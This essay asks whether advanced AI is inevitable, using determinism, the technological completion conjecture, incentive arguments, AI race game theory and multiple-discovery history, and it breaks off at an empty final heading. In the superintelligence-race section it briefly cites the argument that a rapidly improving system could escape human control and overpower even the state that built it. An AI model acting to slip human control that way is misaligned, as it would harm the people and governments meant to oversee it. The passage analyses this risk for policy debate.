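# Is advanced AI inevitable, and how far can any one group steer it?

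## What is being claimed when advanced AI is called inevitable?

Advanced AI means AI systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, whether or not such systems exist yet. Many people believe that its arrival is inevitable. Some conclude that companies should hurry, others that governments should prepare for mass unemployment, and others that campaigning for a slowdown is a waste of time. A careful claim of inevitability specifies an outcome and a set of actors, and means that the outcome will happen whatever those actors do. People arguing about AI usually leave the actors unnamed, and they use "inevitable" for several different outcomes.

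The bluntest statement comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all human jobs. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely settled which technologies humanity will develop, and in what order and manner. They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. In their view, people can likewise postpone AI agents that fully replace human workers, but not prevent them.

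Bernie Sanders, the left-wing US senator, also takes AI as given, but he treats its consequences as open. In a video lecture of October 2025, he said that everybody agrees AI and robotics will transform the country and the world, and that the disagreement is over the effects and who benefits. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) objects that he treats AI as a force arriving from outside society, as do nearly all influential Americans who speak about it, including computer scientists. But Sanders also calls for a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, higher taxes on the wealthy and a national health-care system, because he fears that AI could destroy perhaps 100 million jobs in ten years.

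The technology has advanced quickly. Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models), so he is describing technology his company sells. Coding is also only one kind of intellectual work, and experts disagree widely about how close AI is to doing the rest.

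### Six claims under one word

A person who calls advanced AI inevitable may mean any of the following:

1. Advanced AI is possible. Physical law permits it, and engineers could in principle make it.
2. Someone will build it if nobody prevents them.
3. No ban can hold. Someone will build it even if governments try to prevent them.
4. Its order, timing and form are fixed. Nobody's choices affect when it comes, which technologies come before it, or what shape it takes.
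5. Hard social problems follow from it, whoever builds it.
6. No one faction can change this. A faction is any one group acting on its own judgement: a company, a movement, a party or a single government.

No claim on this list implies the next, although people argue as if each one did. For each step, there is a case where the earlier claim holds and the later one doesn't.

A technology can be possible without ever being built. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Anders Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that the workshops of the day could probably have made the parts accurately enough, yet nobody built most of the device until 1991. Other possible machines will stay unbuilt because nobody wants them. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) gives the example of a machine that spreads caviar on roads, which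 she means as a serious comparison. If a certain kind of AI would very probably ruin whoever switched it on, nobody has an economic reason to make it, although people might still make it by mistake.

A ban may stop a technology even when someone is about to build it. In the 1990s the International Committee of the Red Cross thought that blinding laser weapons would soon be produced and spread. A United Nations protocol of October 1995, in force from July 1998, banned weapons designed to blind people. Sandberg judges that states have largely supported the protocol and that interest in such weapons seems low, though militaries have since developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors, which may get round part of it. This is a case of restraint, meaning a decision not to develop or not to deploy a technology that is within reach, and delay is restraint for a limited time.

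Recreational drugs show the opposite result. Decades of prohibition have not stopped people from making and taking them, so pessimists about bans are right in this case. But the bans changed the form of the technology. Chemists developed designer drugs that fall outside the legal definitions and a new way to synthesise fentanyl, while scientific research into the use of the banned drugs shrank drastically, though it is now recovering for psychedelics. A ban that fails at its purpose can still change which products exist and when they appear.

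We also can't infer from a technology's inevitability how much trouble it will cause once it arrives. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. Barnett and colleagues use the coincidence as evidence that inventions arrive once the conditions for them are in place. Even if they are right, that doesn't establish whether cheap aluminium would be easy or hard for a society to absorb.

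The last gap lies between hard problems and helpless factions. Nuclear weapons brought hard problems to everyone, and a very small group had a hand in when they came. In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized. As Technology and Society tells it, the letter led in the end to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, while Germany never mounted a sustained effort. Had the two men kept quiet, the bomb might well have come later. Nobody can say how much later, and that unknown quantity is the counterfactual effect of their letter: the difference between what happened and what would have happened had they done otherwise. It may be large for the date of an invention and nil for whether the invention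 ever comes. (It can also run the wrong way: Einstein came to regret signing.)

Grace suspects that people miss these gaps because those who worry about AI tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited. If nobody can stall AI forever, they assume that stalling it would gain no time at all, and if a regulation would miss some dangerous projects, they call it worthless. She adds that this may well be unfair to them. Still, it seems about right as a description of how "a ban would only delay it" turns into "a ban would do nothing".

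### Determinism without fatalism

Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Fatalism is the view that what we do makes no difference to the outcome. The two sound alike because determinists and fatalists both say the future is settled, but fatalism does not follow from determinism.

It is an old mistake to conclude that our actions make no difference because an outcome is certain. Cicero records a puzzle called the Idle Argument, which says that if fate has settled that you will recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that fate may have settled both the call and the recovery, with the call helping to bring about the recovery. The same reasoning applies without fate. If causes already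 at work guarantee that some country will prohibit some technology ten years from now, those causes include the campaign, the votes and the arguments that won the votes, and without them there would be no prohibition. The claim that something would have happened whatever we did therefore needs its own evidence, beyond the evidence that it will happen, because it also covers what would have happened if we had acted differently.

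A fatalist about AI has to hold that no act by any actor has a counterfactual effect. Hardly anyone believes this. Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it, and they close by inviting software engineers to help. The invitation makes sense only if the engineers' work would bring the date forward. They also grant that people can delay a technology or regulate its use, but they deny that delay can ever become prevention when the technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. That is a strong claim about incentives, but it is compatible with people's actions affecting when AI arrives and how it is used.

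Believing that advanced AI is inevitable helps bring it about. Technology and Society takes as its motto a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people believe it does, and their belief has consequences. For example, a legislator who thinks no limit can work will not draft one, and the absence of a limit then seems to confirm the legislator's view.

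### The scale at which determinism works

Most scholars of technology reject determinism. The dominant view among them is social constructionism, which holds that people shape a technology at every stage through their choices and disputes. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to defend part of determinism. He observed that academics use "technological determinism" mainly to dismiss a view, and he proposed using it to name a family of claims that put more weight than usual on technology's tendency to develop without anyone steering it, or on its tendency to shape the society around it.

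Whether technology develops independently of human choices is a separate question from how much power it has over society. Someone could believe that people freely choose which machines to build, but that those machines then determine how everybody lives. Someone else could believe that nobody controls when inventions arrive, but that each society uses them as it likes. Of the six claims, the ones about building, bans and timing concern technology's independence, and the one about social problems concerns its power over society, so evidence for one kind of claim is not evidence for the other.

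Dafoe's more useful argument is that determinists and constructionists can both be right if each keeps to the proper scale. He argued that determinist claims fit long periods and whole societies better than single decisions, because military and economic competition constrains which arrangements survive, and this takes time and many competitors. Someone looking closely at one laboratory in one year would see budgets, rivalries and people changing their minds.

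The far future can be easier to foresee than the near future. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gives the example of a traveller. You may have no idea where she will be an hour into her journey and still be confident that she will have arrived after five hours. Penicillin is a similar case. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but, as Grace recounts, nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. It seems very likely that antibiotics would have been developed within a century, but the decade in which they arrived depended on whether anyone took an interest. The decade mattered because bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

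This limits how useful determinism is as a guide to AI policy. The decisions in dispute (whether to permit a training run, pass a law or sign a treaty) are single decisions with effects over a few years, and Dafoe's condition gives determinism the least support in such cases. Someone nearly certain that advanced AI will exist by 2200 could infer almost nothing from that about what a government can achieve by 2030.

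### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom also gave the most careful version of the long-run claim. He starts with a mild expectation that if technology continues to develop on a broad front, people will in time obtain most of the important basic capabilities it could provide. He calls the bolder version the technological completion conjecture: if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain *all* the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give them. "Possible" here means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The reasoning is that a capability will not stay out of reach just because funders ignore one route to it. Someone may reach it by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the ignored route so easy that it takes only a tiny effort.

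Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would ever reach it, or people might be able to develop some technology but never do so, even though other research continues. Even if the conjecture is true, the result it predicts could be avoided, because it applies only if development continues, and development might effectively stop before the work is complete.

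Sandberg considers a more literal objection. Resources and time are finite, while the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of their parts, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He finds this uninteresting, because he cares about whether a civilisation could get any significant capability that someone in it wanted. He reads the conjecture as claiming that early choices affect which technologies a civilisation has only for a while, and that in the long run it develops the ones it missed.

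If advanced AI is possible, it surely counts as an important basic capability, so the conjecture covers it. But the conjecture gives no dates, so a ban that held for two hundred years would not contradict it. Bostrom also says that having a capability does not imply using it, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on institutions and on chance. Sandberg illustrates the importance of order with vaccines, which had no strong reason to come after long-range sea voyages. If they had come first, the New World might have escaped its great pandemics, and the same technologies would still have existed in the end.

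Sandberg sees good reason for people to coordinate to try to stop the conjecture from coming true, because some of the technologies it covers could end the world. But he isn't hopeful, since none of the bans he reviews was fully effective. If the conjecture is even roughly right, he expects someone to develop cheap and deadly technologies sooner or later, despite any bans. He attributes this to the difficulty of influencing large numbers of people, some of whom will always be outliers, and says it does not require technology to have a will of its own.

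### Who holds what

The founders of Mechanize accept nearly the whole list, though they allow for some delay. They think that full automation is desirable and that people should speed it up. Grace disputes the step from saying a technology is possible to saying it will be built, and the step from there to saying bans will fail. She guesses that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces against those choices are weaker than most people suppose.

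*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, argues from history that states and companies have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, many of which looked inevitable at the time. Maas uses the word "restraint" only for holding back indefinitely. He listed about 160 candidate cases but cautioned that many still needed much further analysis. He argued for studying restraint as a strategy but did not yet recommend adopting it.

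Amodei is harder to place because he both builds the technology and warns about it. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on risks he considers imminent. Its title treats powerful AI as a stage that a civilisation has to live through. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay worth reading more for its remedies than for its warnings. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that political institutions move too slowly, and likens them to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a whole day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest.

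## Why might a powerful technology be too rewarding to prohibit?

The main reason people give for thinking that no ban on advanced AI can hold is the incentive argument: if a technology offers a large and quick advantage, someone will build it, because someone always gains by building it. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, made a full case for it in their essay of October 2025. They don't number their premises, but the reasoning runs roughly like this:

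1. Some technologies give people a capability that they can't get in any other way.
2. If that capability brings an overwhelming economic or military advantage, and brings it quickly, anyone who goes without it soon falls far behind.
3. Several companies or states could develop the technology, and at least one of them will want the advantage or fear that a rival will get it.
4. A ban can therefore delay the technology or regulate its use, but can't prevent it.
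5. AI that fully replaces human workers is a technology of this kind, so someone will build it.

The third premise is only implicit in the essay, though the conclusion depends heavily on it. The first two allow Barnett and colleagues to set aside the obvious counterexamples. Countries could hold back nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity, and they could hold back human cloning because its benefits would take decades to arrive. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the claim hard to test. Whenever people give up a valuable technology, a defender of the argument can say afterwards that it had a substitute or that its benefits were slow to appear.

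Barnett and colleagues argue that AI tools are no substitute for full automation by comparing two ways of cleaning rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so the number of people limits the number of clean rooms, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand autonomous robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues think full automation has the same advantage in virtually every job, and that any nation that declines AI will quickly fall far behind the rest of the world.

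But a country might be able to give up the most general AI systems and keep much of the wealth. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think it may be plausible that several narrow systems, each superhuman at its own task, could bring economic benefits similar to those of a single general one. The room-cleaning robot is itself fairly narrow, so the example supports the case for automation better than the case for the kind of AI that people most want to ban.

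Barnett and colleagues have a commercial interest in the conclusion, since an essay that presents full automation as unstoppable and desirable also gives readers a reason to invest in Mechanize or work there. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and people with no stake in automation make it too, but it is a reason to check the premises the essay covers only briefly, especially the assumption that whoever builds the technology enjoys the advantage.

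### How competition punishes abstainers

Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who defended part of technological determinism, proposed a mechanism, military–economic adaptationism, that would make the second premise true over long periods. Societies use different technologies, organise themselves differently, and compete in war and trade. A society that declines a powerful technology risks losing territory, markets or its independence to one that accepts it. Its rulers may foresee this and copy the rival. If they don't, the rival's way of doing things spreads at their expense. After enough rounds, most of the surviving societies have the technology, even if nobody wanted that outcome.

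Dafoe's mechanism doesn't predict how any particular state will respond. In *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, Haym and Motin (2025) ask why Meiji Japan modernised its state while Qing China failed to. Both faced pressure from industrial powers, so the pressure alone can't explain the difference. The fall of the Qing dynasty fits the mechanism, in which states that don't adapt fall, but it tells us little about what any government will do next.

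In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tested statistically whether countries adopt new technology faster when power is more evenly spread among states, which they treat as a sign of stronger competition. They reason that new technology usually hurts someone at home, such as the owners of the old machines, who then lobby to block it. A government that feels secure may give in to them, but one that fears attack or coercion has more reason to overrule them.

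They followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Their main regression uses 82,567 observations, each recording how much per-person use of one technology grew in one country in one year. They measured concentration with an index that combines each state's share of the world's population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production.

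When concentration fell by one standard deviation from its mean, expected growth in use rose from 4.26% to 5.6% a year, an increase of about 31%. This effect was larger than that of war, civil war or a comparable shift in how democratic a country was. Across 188 yearly world averages, concentration alone accounted for about 40% of the variation in the pace of adoption. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. The link was about 20% stronger without televisions and cash machines, which are of little help in a conflict.

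Sweden's parliament, for example, debated and rejected state funding for railways for more than a quarter of a century, and private attempts failed. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, Sweden decided on large public investment, and Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. People had known about the military use of railways for years, so the change in policy came from greater worry. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15% of government revenue on building railways.

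These findings support Dafoe's mechanism, but only part of the incentive argument. Milner and Solstad measured adoption, and they found no link between the concentration of power and the *invention* of their twenty technologies. Their study is therefore evidence about how fast advanced AI would spread once it existed, and much weaker evidence about whether someone would build it. They also chose technologies that many countries had come to use widely, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often countries jointly reject a technology. The effect they found is large, but it is an effect on the speed of adoption. Their main regression explains only about 9% of the variation between individual countries and technologies, and they stress how much governments can do to slow a technology or speed it up.

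None of the twenty technologies threatened to destroy the country that adopted it, either. Nobody deciding on Sweden's railways had to consider whether they might destroy the country, though a minister could worry that they would lose money, and opponents said they might spread cholera.

### Counting the actors

The third premise of the incentive argument, that at least one capable actor will go ahead, can seem to follow almost from arithmetic. Suppose that each actor able to build a technology abstains in any given year with probability 0.98, independently of the other actors and of earlier years. The probability that all *n* actors abstain for *T* years is then 0.98 to the power *nT*. With 5 actors over ten years, this is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. With 20 actors, it is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.02, so someone will almost certainly build the technology within the decade even though each actor is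 very restrained.

The result depends on the assumptions. The following table keeps the ten-year period and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | 5 actors | 20 actors |
|---|---|---|
| Each abstains independently, 0.98 a year | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| A law raises each actor's figure to 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| All actors decide alike, 0.98 a year | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The least realistic assumption is that governments and companies decide independently. They read the same research, react to the same accidents and watch one another. If they all reach the same decision each year, it makes no difference how many there are. Their decisions presumably fall somewhere between complete independence and perfect agreement, and events could change how closely they match. A frightening accident might make everyone cautious at once, and a rumour that one country has started might make the others start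 too.

The number of actors can also change. A chokepoint is an input that few suppliers control, such as advanced chips, and a government that controls one can prevent many others from developing the technology. In the calculation, this means using the column for 5 actors instead of the column for 20. Katzke and Futerman expect that only well-resourced states controlling AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories could build the first superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all intellectual tasks). They think the United States is uniquely placed to do so and that China may be able to compete. If computing becomes cheap enough, though, the number of capable actors will grow again, and the law will have to restrain many actors instead of a few.

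Barnett and colleagues could correctly point out that any constant chance of defection, however small, eventually leads to defection, so bans only delay. But the delay can vary by decades. With 20 independent actors, raising each one's yearly chance of complying from 0.98 to 0.998 lengthens the average wait for the first defection from about 3 years to about 25.

This problem can arise even when everyone means well. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse, which can occur when any one member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus. Each person judges whether the step would do good, and everyone's judgement is a bit off. If each acts whenever their own estimate is positive, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic, and that may well be the person who has made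 the largest mistake.

For example, say a project would do one unit of harm, and each actor's estimate of its value contains a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. A single actor would wrongly conclude that the project is beneficial about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake rises to about 58% with 5 independent actors and about 97% with 20. If the 5 agreed to go ahead only when a majority thought the project wise, the chance of a mistake would drop to about 3%. For this reason, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position compare their reasons before acting alone, or defer to the group. If any single member can veto a project, however, the group will block too many good ones.

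The incentive argument doesn't assume that anyone has bad intentions. In an AI race, a sincere company that wrongly believes its system is safe could do as much damage as a reckless one. But institutions can use majority decisions and shared evidence to weaken this "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for the most overoptimistic actor to go ahead when anyone can act alone.

### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

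So far each actor has had a fixed chance of building. In a race, though, an actor's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, and people usually describe this as a prisoner's dilemma. Grace sets out an arms race with simple numbers. Building weapons lowers a side's payoff by one unit. A side with more weapons than its rival takes everything the rival has, worth ten units. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is your rival's.

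| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −1, −1 | 9, −10 |
| You hold back | −10, 9 | 0, 0 |

If your rival builds, you lose one unit by building and ten by holding back. If your rival holds back, you gain nine by building and nothing by holding back. You do better by building either way, and so does your rival, so you both build and lose one unit, when you could both have held back and lost nothing. People have this situation in mind when they say that countries can't risk stopping. Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes keep up cooperation by threatening to retaliate later, but that threat is of little use if the first round decides everything.

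Grace thinks this game describes AI poorly if AI might well destroy the world. She changes it so that if either side builds, both are certain to lose everything. She calls this version a suicide race, though neither side has a reason to race. A builder would use up one unit and lose ten as a result, so nobody who understood the game would build, whatever their rival was planning.

Few people are that pessimistic, so she also considers a game in which building brings a 50% chance of ruin for everyone. If the world survives, a side that built alone takes everything, as before. The expected payoffs are now:

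| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| You hold back | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

You now want to do whatever your rival does. It is stable for both sides to build or for both to hold back, but each side prefers that both hold back. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each side mainly needs assurance that the other will hold back.

You can also use Grace's numbers to find where one game turns into another as the probability of ruin, *p*, changes. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p* on average and holding back together is worth 0, so you would break a mutual pause only if *p* were below 45%. If your rival is building, joining in is worth −1 − 10*p* on average and holding back is worth −10, so you would join in as long as *p* were below 90%. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below 45% and an assurance game between 45% and 90%. Above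 90%, holding back is better whatever your rival does.

These percentages mean little in themselves. Grace says she made up the parameters and that human extinction is not really ten times as bad as the cost of researching powerful AI. If ruin were a loss of 100 units instead of 10, and everything else stayed the same, the lower threshold would fall from 45% to about 8%. So a government that thinks extinction is much worse than losing to a rival may have good reason to keep a mutual pause even when it thinks the risk is fairly small.

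The upper threshold doesn't move because, in Grace's game, the world faces the same risk whether one side builds or both do. If a rival builds, holding back doesn't protect you and affects only who wins if the world survives. Many advocates of racing seem to assume something like this, and they are right if the assumption holds.

Joining the race stops being the better choice if a second racer makes ruin sufficiently more likely, for example because both sides then cut corners. Suppose ruin is still a loss of 100 units, but the risk is 20% if one side builds and 30% if both do. You would then lose 31 units on average by joining and 28 by holding back, so holding back is better even though your rival is building.

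Grace built a more complicated model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of your safety work also benefits your rival. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and the rival is somewhat more likely than you to handle the future badly if it wins. In her model, you do best by putting all your effort into safety, even though these conditions seem to favor racing. You give up any chance of winning, but getting the rival halfway to safety is worth more. She doubts that the model is very good, and concludes only that the right choice depends heavily on numbers nobody knows.

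Grace's friends answer that if a rival is going to build powerful AI anyway, might ignore your safety research, and has worse values than yours, then even a small chance of deciding what happens to the whole future could be worth the risk. This is probably the best case for racing in a dangerous world. It assumes that rival groups of humans would create very different futures, but Grace suspects that most would end up somewhere similar with so much intelligence to help them.

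### How careful the racers are

Grace's simple games treat building as a yes-or-no choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that everyone races and models how cautious the teams are. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

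In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the reduction only adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1.

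With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams halve their enmity, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. Risk also falls as *μ* rises, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

Knowing one another's progress can make disaster more likely. With two bitter rivals and *μ* = 2, there is no risk if neither team knows anyone's capability. If each team knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks. If both teams know each other's capability as well, the chance rises to about 42%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the case where no team knows any capability, since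 nobody knew how hard AI would be. Companies now publish their models' scores on shared tests, which brings the race closer to the case where every team knows every capability.

Nobody in the model can choose not to race, so it isn't evidence that a race is unavoidable. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out enmities above 1 and treat a disaster as no worse than the success of a fully hated rival. Someone who thinks human extinction would be far worse than a Chinese or American victory will find that the model makes recklessness look too attractive.

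### A prize worth starting a war over

Katzke and Futerman respond to advocates of a national race to superintelligence, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give whoever had it complete military dominance. The same year, a US congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level general AI. The argument for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would then be a terrible idea.

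Superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage only if it could defeat the other side's nuclear deterrent. A nuclear-armed rival would then see the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the work was complete. The state could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, but that contradicts the assumption that governments understand them. Hiding the project is hardly possible at the scale required. Rivals might also hold off because they expected to win themselves, but then the race would be close and nobody could count on victory.

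*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly objects that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war, and could then intimidate or disarm China with acceptable losses.

A state racing to build advanced AI would gain a decisive advantage only if capabilities improved very quickly, because other states could keep up with gradual progress. Katzke and Futerman argue that such rapid improvement is also when people are most likely to lose control of the system. A machine that could overpower a rival's army could also overpower the army of the state that built it. Even if the state kept control, the few people running the project would have more power than a democracy could easily check.

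Katzke and Futerman conclude that the governments they imagine face a trust dilemma, their name for an assurance game. Each government prefers that nobody races, and would race only if it expected the others to. Whether each could check that the others had stopped is a separate problem.

The danger of war is the weakest part of this argument. Attacking a nuclear power is close to suicidal, and the United States did not attack the Soviet bomb programme even when it had a nuclear monopoly. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival might try sabotage or a limited strike and expect the war to stay limited. That is possible, but a government would have to be very sure that superintelligence was both near and decisive before it took that chance. The point about speed is harder to answer, because competitors can't give up the sudden jump in capability without also giving up the advantage they are racing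 for.

None of this defeats Mechanize's argument, because the trap applies to governments racing for military dominance and doesn't remove the ordinary commercial incentive. A company that automates accounting doesn't need to disarm China to make money, and a country can fear falling behind economically without believing that AI will be a decisive weapon.

### Beliefs about risk

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines these possibilities in one model. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their choices depend on how far one is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and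 how bad they think a loss of control would be. Unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a catastrophe can be worse than losing the race.

If two states competing to build superintelligence both think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear catastrophe less than losing, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. At intermediate levels of fear, they may face an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the other does, or the leader may prefer to pause while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's prize is smaller. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, since neither side can then be confident that racing would succeed.

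Roussel and colleagues concede that there seems to be little room for a moratorium now, but argue that room is growing because people increasingly see AI as dangerous. Much of their evidence consists of open letters and opinion polls. In one 2023 poll, for example, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. This is evidence of what researchers and voters think, but the model is about what governments believe and what each thinks the other believes.

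One optimist may be enough to start the race. With Grace's original numbers, if you put the chance of ruin at 60% and your rival puts it at 5%, your rival will build whatever you do. You would have kept a mutual pause, but that is no longer possible. You now expect to lose 7 units by building and 10 by holding back, so you build too, even though you believe the race will probably destroy you both.

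## Do inventions arrive whatever anyone decides?

Barnett and colleagues also make a historical argument about how technologies come within reach, whereas the incentive argument is about what people do once they have. They think each invention depends on earlier ones, and that someone makes it soon after those are in place, whoever is working at the time. If they are right, when one inventor holds back, someone else will soon make the same invention.

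Their main evidence is that people who have never heard of each other often invent the same thing. Besides the aluminium process that Hall and Héroult both found in 1886, they cite the telephone and the jet engine. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone. The same day, Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat (a notice that an inventor meant to apply for a patent) for an almost identical design. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran a jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his the next month.

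In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions don't depend on any single inventor and are inevitable if the preconditions are in place. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected more than 260 such cases. He argued that these "multiples" are the normal pattern in science and that "singletons", discoveries made only once, are the ones that need explaining. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley claims that surveys show two or more teams inventing almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time.

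But Merton attached a second condition. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated *and* a good number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. Barnett and colleagues rely mostly on the first condition. The second leaves more room for choice, because people can decide what to pay attention to.

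### What a list of multiples leaves out

A list of discoveries leaves out the ideas that nobody had. We can use a simple mathematical model from Merton's theory to see how many might be missing. Suppose each possible discovery attracts one successful discoverer on average during some period, and the discoverers work independently. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution, so a fraction 1/(*e* × *k*!) of the possible discoveries have exactly *k* discoverers. About 37% have none, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. A historian would find that 42% of the discoveries made were multiples, and might well conclude that discovery was inevitable, although people had missed more than a third of what they could have found.

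Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested the Poisson model on 12,564 influential papers from 1900 to 2020. They looked for papers that had displaced their most-cited source, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the old one. They counted several papers displacing the same source as a multiple discovery. The model fitted badly because a few sources had many successors and most had few. Li and colleagues still take their results as support for Merton's claim that discoveries are inevitable. But if some problems attract many researchers and others almost none, the share of ideas that everyone misses should be higher than in the Poisson model.

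Their method also shows how hard it is to define "the same discovery". Alan Turing and Alonzo Church both displaced a 1931 paper by Kurt Gödel, but Turing described an imaginary machine and Church invented a notation for functions. Li and colleagues also say that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results.

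Counts of simultaneous discoveries can also include work that wasn't independent. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) classifies 64 of 80 annotated papers as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of the 64 the same scientists had spread one finding over several publications. That leaves 34 independent cases, or a little over 40% of the 80 papers.

Almost anything can count as a multiple discovery if it is described loosely enough. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes the view that nobody simultaneously discovered the conservation of energy, but that various people came up with pieces of the theory in a rapid and disorderly way. Similarly, *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history that names 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. Many of the early bulbs lit up but were impractical, which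 matters if you are counting usable bulbs rather than ideas.

Barnett and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence that avoids the problem of shared knowledge. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, Aztec society had developed separately from Spain's for over 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farming, street grids around central plazas, currency, monumental buildings and officials who collected taxes, and neither had copied these from the other.

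But Barnett and colleagues chose the similarities. Only one of the two societies had ships that could cross an ocean, and that difference determined which one conquered the other. They also count zero as common to both, but Spain got it from India through the Arab world. "Irrigated farming" and "bureaucracy" are very broad categories. The comparison is decent evidence that large societies will find some way to feed cities and record taxes, but it does little to show that they will develop the same machines in the same order.

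### How often two people have the same idea

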